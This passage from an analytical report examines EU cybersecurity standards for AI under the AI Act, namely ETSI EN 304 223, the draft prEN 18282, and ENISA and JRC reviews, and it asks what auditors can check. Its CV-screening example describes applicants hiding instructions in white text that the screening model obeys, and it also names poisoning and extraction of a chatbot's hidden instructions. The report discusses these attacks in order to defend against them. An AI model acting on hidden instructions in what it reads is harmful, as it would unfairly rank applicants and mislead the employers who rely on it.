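Most of the provisions are process requirements. The table sorts five of them by what they would let an auditor check.

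| Provision in EN 304 223 | Kind of requirement | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling should address "AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference" | Process (recommended) | Whether the threat model covers these attacks and is up to date |
| Developers shall document how they obtained public training data | Process | The records |
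| Developers shall release cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for the model components they share | Process that prescribes a technique | Whether the hashes match the files |
| Released models shall have been "tested as part of a security assessment process" | Test, but with no specified procedure | Whether the developer ran some security test |
| Systems shall be designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Result, but with no threshold | Very little, unless the auditor chooses the attacks and the pass mark |

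The provision on threat modelling does not name adversarial examples, although its list is open-ended. The provision on testing lets the developer choose the attacks, so a fixed list of old attack prompts might satisfy it. Another provision recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills.

ETSI is more candid about the limits of defences. Its standard warns that poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, "if at all", and that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the system's operator, who must tell the users. This is sensible while defences are immature, because an employer who knows that hidden text can fool the CV software can have a person check its rankings.

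Two companion documents supply some of the missing detail. TR 104 128 gives implementation examples. It derives from the UK's implementation guide, which includes examples of compliance, according to Hunton's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*. TS 104 216 explains how to assess a system's conformity with the provisions. EN 304 223 lists both as informative references, so a company can claim to follow the standard without using either.

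### Whether following EN 304 223 proves compliance with the AI Act

Although EN 304 223 is a European Standard, complying with it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission requested standards for the Act from CEN and CENELEC, not from ETSI, and by February 2026 it had cited no standard for the Act. EN 304 223 also has no annex mapping its provisions to Article 15, and it mentions the Act only to explain how terms such as "developer" relate to the Act's roles. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists "None" under "Directives or regulations" in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

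A provider can still use the standard to organise its work and show a regulator what it has done, but the regulator does not have to accept this as proof of compliance. Some provisions, such as those on staff training, would probably fail the Commission's review if JTC 21 copied them into a harmonised standard.

### What a baseline can and cannot do

Process requirements have a good record in ordinary software. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, report that after the company adopted a secure development process, known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between two versions of its database software. These are Microsoft's own before-and-after comparisons, and other changes may explain part of the drop.

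The comparison with AI is also limited, because programmers can usually fix an ordinary bug that a security process finds, but developers may have no reliable fix for an adversarial example. The process still helps with stolen passwords, excessive permissions and unverified downloads, which attackers can exploit no matter how robust the model is.

An auditor can check most of the provisions today. The provisions should also stay useful for longer than a numerical threshold, because a new attack can be added to the threat model without making the standard obsolete.

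However, a provider could follow nearly all of EN 304 223 and still sell a model that is easily fooled. For example, the maker of a door camera might include the printed badge in its threat model, test it and find that the camera admits everyone who wears one. The maker could then document the problem and warn the building's owner, who might decide that a guard would cost too much. The only provision they would clearly risk breaching is the one about withstanding attacks. An auditor could pass this camera under a loose reading of that provision, but would have to fail almost every image classifier on the market under a strict one.

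The standard also lets operators choose their controls by considering cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This approach is normal in corporate security, where a company mostly risks its own money and data. It fits the AI Act poorly, because the people who would be harmed if an attacker fooled a medical scanner or credit-scoring model have no say in how much risk the company tolerates.

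## How EU advisers and the draft standard deal with immature defences

The EU's advisers warned early that some defences for AI models were too immature to standardise. They recommended securing the system around the model as well as the model itself, and JTC 21's draft standard, prEN 18282, allows this. The draft also lets providers use other measures where a technique isn't feasible. The standard's strictness will depend largely on what providers must prove about those other measures.

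### ENISA on the reach of existing standards

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the existing standards in March 2023, two months before the Commission first requested any for the AI Act. Its report, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), treats AI as essentially software, so standards that protect software should help to protect AI too. It singles out ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management. Often, these standards lack only an explanation of how they apply to AI. For example, quality standards already cover data manipulation, but they don't use the word "poisoning", which a developer might look for.

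However, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations rather than products, so a supplier could satisfy both and still sell a scan reader that a sticker fools. Bezombes and colleagues also found gaps in metrics, testing procedures and the tracing of data and components. They found no standard that adequately described the skills needed to audit or test AI systems. That gap is serious for adversarial testing, because a failed attack by an unskilled tester is only weak evidence that a system is secure.

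They also name areas where the technology itself was "not yet quite mature enough to be standardised". Research on adversarial examples, on measuring and certifying robustness, and on poisoning was still active, and the results were often not comparable. Committees could write first standards in some of these areas, but would probably have to revise them regularly.

Continuous learning is their example of such a gap. A fraud detector that retrains on each day's transactions gives an attacker a new chance to poison it every day. The provider would have to continuously validate the data, monitor the model and reassess the risks. This is possible in principle but was still a research problem.

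The draft law that ENISA reviewed required only measures to "prevent and control for" data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The final Act added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, so the standard has more to cover. But it also added detection, response and resolution, which probably makes the standard easier to write, because a company can do all three without a reliable way to prevent the attack.

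### The Joint Research Centre on systems with insecure models

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, considered whether an AI system can comply when its model is insecure. Its *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) applies the Act's cybersecurity requirement to the whole system, as Nolte and colleagues later did. Providers should therefore assess all the system's security risks and combine proven cybersecurity practices with AI-specific controls throughout the system's life.

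The JRC accepts that the state of the art for securing models is limited. It thinks a system can still comply if measures outside the model reduce the risk effectively, but that this will not always be possible, and some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. A provider could not lawfully sell such a system once Article 15 applies, so a standard that follows this advice needs requirements that a system can fail.

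In 2024, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* set out what the standards should contain. The JRC accepts that a standard can't prescribe security measures in advance for every system. A standard can still require a risk assessment and a mitigation plan, define the security objectives, and specify how to test whether a system meets them. The objectives should apply mainly to the system as a whole, especially where perfect protection of the model or dataset is unrealistic.

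For a door camera, such an objective might be to keep out people without permission to enter. A tester could check this at the door, regardless of the camera's robust accuracy.

The JRC also warns that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and that many abstract requirements would be counterproductive. It wants the standards to deal with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international standards tend to protect the organisation that uses the AI.

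### What the draft asks providers to do

On 7 May 2026, JTC 21 sent prEN 18282 out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on a draft. The full text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is for sale, but the introduction, scope, many of the definitions and the table of contents are free. The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, and their headings show the order of work.

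| Clause | Subject, according to the headings | Illustration for CV-screening software | Likely kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Overall framework and required outcomes | The provider states what the software must withstand | Process, possibly with results to reach |
| 6 | Circumstances, including assets and deployment | It records who can submit a CV and how employers use the ranking | Process |
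| 7 | Vulnerabilities | It notes that the model may obey instructions inside a CV | Process |
| 8 | Threats | It considers an applicant who hides instructions in white text | Process |
| 9 | Risks and risk acceptance | It estimates how often this might happen and whom it would harm | Process |
| 10 | Measures | It chooses ways to stop the trick or limit the damage | Process, possibly with prescribed techniques |
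| 11 | Testing and acceptance criteria | It submits doctored CVs and counts how many rise in the ranking | Test, possibly with thresholds |
| 12 | Documentation | It records the choices and results | Process |

Clause 10 covers the five threats in Article 15(5) and divides the measures against each into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. To prevent the hidden-text attack, the provider might delete invisible characters before the model reads the file. It might detect an attempt by comparing the file's text with what a person would see on the page, and respond by holding the application for a recruiter to read. To resolve the problem, it could repair the file converter and rank the affected applicants again. Control means limiting the consequences over time, for instance by never letting the software reject anyone automatically.

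These 25 subclauses fill less than 12 pages, about half a page each. Half a page is enough to state an objective and name some options, but probably not to specify a defence in detail. Generative AI has a single subclause of about a page, which is not divided into the five parts. This seems like little guidance, given that Nasr and colleagues broke most of the language-model defences they attacked.

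The draft covers testing in less than four pages. The headings include poisoning tests, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Another heading is "Attacker knowledge assumptions", so the draft at least reflects the fact that a test result depends on the threat model. EN 304 223, by comparison, requires a security test but specifies no procedure.

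The draft has no normative references (other documents that users must follow to comply), so any compulsory test procedure would have to fit into those four pages. More likely, the provider selects the attacks and justifies the selection, as the heading "Identification of relevant adversarial attacks" suggests.

Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is binding, while the examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures in Annex A are not. This division is sensible because assets such as training data and model weights change more slowly than attacks. Controls on the provider's organisation are only recommended, which should suit the Commission's reviewers, who want requirements to concern the product.

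### Definitions that widen or narrow the duty

Some of the draft standard's definitions go beyond the plainest reading of the Act. Under them, data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system looks up while running, and confidentiality attacks include extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. The standard's scope also covers "organizational and technical solutions", although Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones, so a guard beside a face scanner could count as part of the protection.

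CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which is narrower than the Act's coverage of any input designed to make the model err. A printed badge changes a large part of the picture, so it fits the draft's definition badly. The draft's separate definition of model evasion is broad enough to include the badge, but a provider who reads only the definition of an adversarial example might test only faint pixel changes.

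The definition of cybersecurity risk, which refers to "loss or disruption", has a bigger problem. A note adapted from an information-security standard associates the risk with harm to an organisation. Under that wording, a provider of CV-screening software could rate hidden text in a CV as a low risk, because it harms other applicants, not the employer.

The introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and the draft includes the Act's general definition of risk. But the JRC warned against focusing on organisations, and the note repeats that focus. JTC 21 could fix this by adding affected people to the note.

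### Principle 3 and the promise of objective criteria

The introduction lists four principles for interpreting and applying the whole document. Principle 3 is that security techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures that it can justify in its technical documentation.

This is a reasonable response to the evidence. If a standard made adversarial training compulsory, a hospital supplier could have to accept a less accurate scanner to protect against faint pixel changes that nobody may ever attempt. Principle 3 would let the supplier protect the image files from tampering instead.

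But the wording leaves open why a technique is unattainable. Nobody may have invented it, it may not work on this type of model, or the provider may find it too expensive, which depends partly on the provider's budget. The principle also doesn't require the alternative to give comparable protection.

If the maker of a door camera cannot stop printed badges from fooling its model, it could also require a key card, or it could retrain the model every three months on the badges it has caught. Both are alternative measures, and a competent engineer could justify either in writing. A test at the door would show the difference between them, even without a mature defence for the model. Someone with a new badge and no card would get past the retrained system but not the system that requires a card.

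The scope goes beyond a written justification, stating that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal". This can fit with Principle 3 if the criteria also apply to alternatives. The provider would then be free to choose any method that met the criteria.

If the provider sets the goal, the criteria could be objective but easy to meet. The maker of the camera could aim to stop half of all badge attacks, stop 55% of them in a fair test, and pass. The JRC wanted the standard itself to define the objectives, and JTC 21 could do so in clause 5.3, "Required outcomes".

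The subclause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two subclauses on testing and the start of the clause on documentation, so it has no room for detailed thresholds for different attacks and types of system. It could still contain a general rule, such as that the remaining risk must be acceptable under the provider's risk assessment. But competent teams could disagree about how to apply such a rule, as they already can with the words "where appropriate".

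The presumption of conformity would give a loose reading of Principle 3 legal consequences. If a documented excuse were enough to meet the cited standard, an authority would have to show that the excuse was inadequate, with no agreed measure of adequacy. The systems that the JRC thought might be unable to comply could then be presumed compliant because of their documentation.

Principle 4 is less troubling. It disclaims "guarantees against all possible attacks", but Article 15 does not require such guarantees. It also says that mitigation should be "evidence-based" and in line with the state of the art. A provider who cites the disclaimer after a successful attack should therefore still have to produce the evidence for its defences.

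### Why the standards are late

The Commission's deadline for the standards was 31 August 2025. JTC 21's catalogue entries show that three of the drafts reached public enquiry late: those on cybersecurity, logging (in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*) and quality management (in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*).

| Draft | Due at enquiry | Sent to enquiry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management, prEN 18286 | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 weeks |
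| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 36 weeks |
| Logging, prEN 18229-1 | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 67 weeks |

One cause of delay, documented in the JRC's 2024 brief, was that committee members struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. This tested "the limits of decision-making processes".

The table gives little support for immature science as the main cause of the delays, although ENISA had predicted gaps for adversarial examples and poisoning. The logging draft was almost twice as late as the cybersecurity draft, even though recording what a system does is ordinary engineering. Immature defences may have slowed the work on cybersecurity, but the drafters still produced a subclause for every attack that Article 15(5) names.

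Robustness has had a more complicated history. In its *AI trustworthiness framework*, Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a joint project on accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of a series on trustworthiness. The project began in May 2025. A later DIN entry for Part 2 keeps the same title, but its abstract is about transparency. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as "Transparency".

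On 4 August 2026, DIN recorded the start of separate projects on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5), so the robustness project began almost a year after the Commission's deadline. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers non-binding guidance on robustness until harmonised standards are available.

This restart is weak evidence about defences against attackers, because those defences belong in prEN 18282, which a different working group is drafting. Work on accuracy also had to restart, even though methods for measuring accuracy are much better established.

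A better explanation may be that one standard has to cover very different systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under what disturbances. Software that reads medical scans might need to detect tumours just as well when the X-ray machine changes, while CV-screening software might need to rank applicants the same way when they use a different file format. The paper finds that the planned standards are still too general to give providers the range of technical options that the Commission requested. The half-page subclauses in prEN 18282 could have the same weakness.

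Outsiders cannot easily check any of these explanations, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this and about what it considers the dominance of large technology companies. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission had told the campaigners that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication of the minutes.

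The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026). She pointed out that the standards involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. One such discretionary choice is how many badge attacks a door camera may let through.

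### The shortcut to publication

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not identify. They also decided that a standard can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. In that case, JTC 21 will use the comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it is to start preparing immediately after publication.

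Publishing quickly and revising later is an awkward compromise for an immature field. It gives providers something to work with, and a second version can take account of new attacks. But if the vote is skipped, the first version could be published even after a security researcher points out during the enquiry that its adversarial tests would let a weak defence through. The Commission's review would then be the only remaining chance to stop that version from gaining legal effect.

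The standards bodies wanted the key standards available by the end of 2026. According to Portail Qualité, prEN 18282 was still under development in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue gives its publication date as 12 January 2027.

The quality-management standard gives a rough idea of how long the cybersecurity standard might take. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the quality-management standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, making it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. That was almost a year after its enquiry began. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in late April 2027, about seven months before Article 15 starts to apply to the first high-risk systems. It could easily take longer, because the cybersecurity standard also has to settle how to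 test a model against an attacker.
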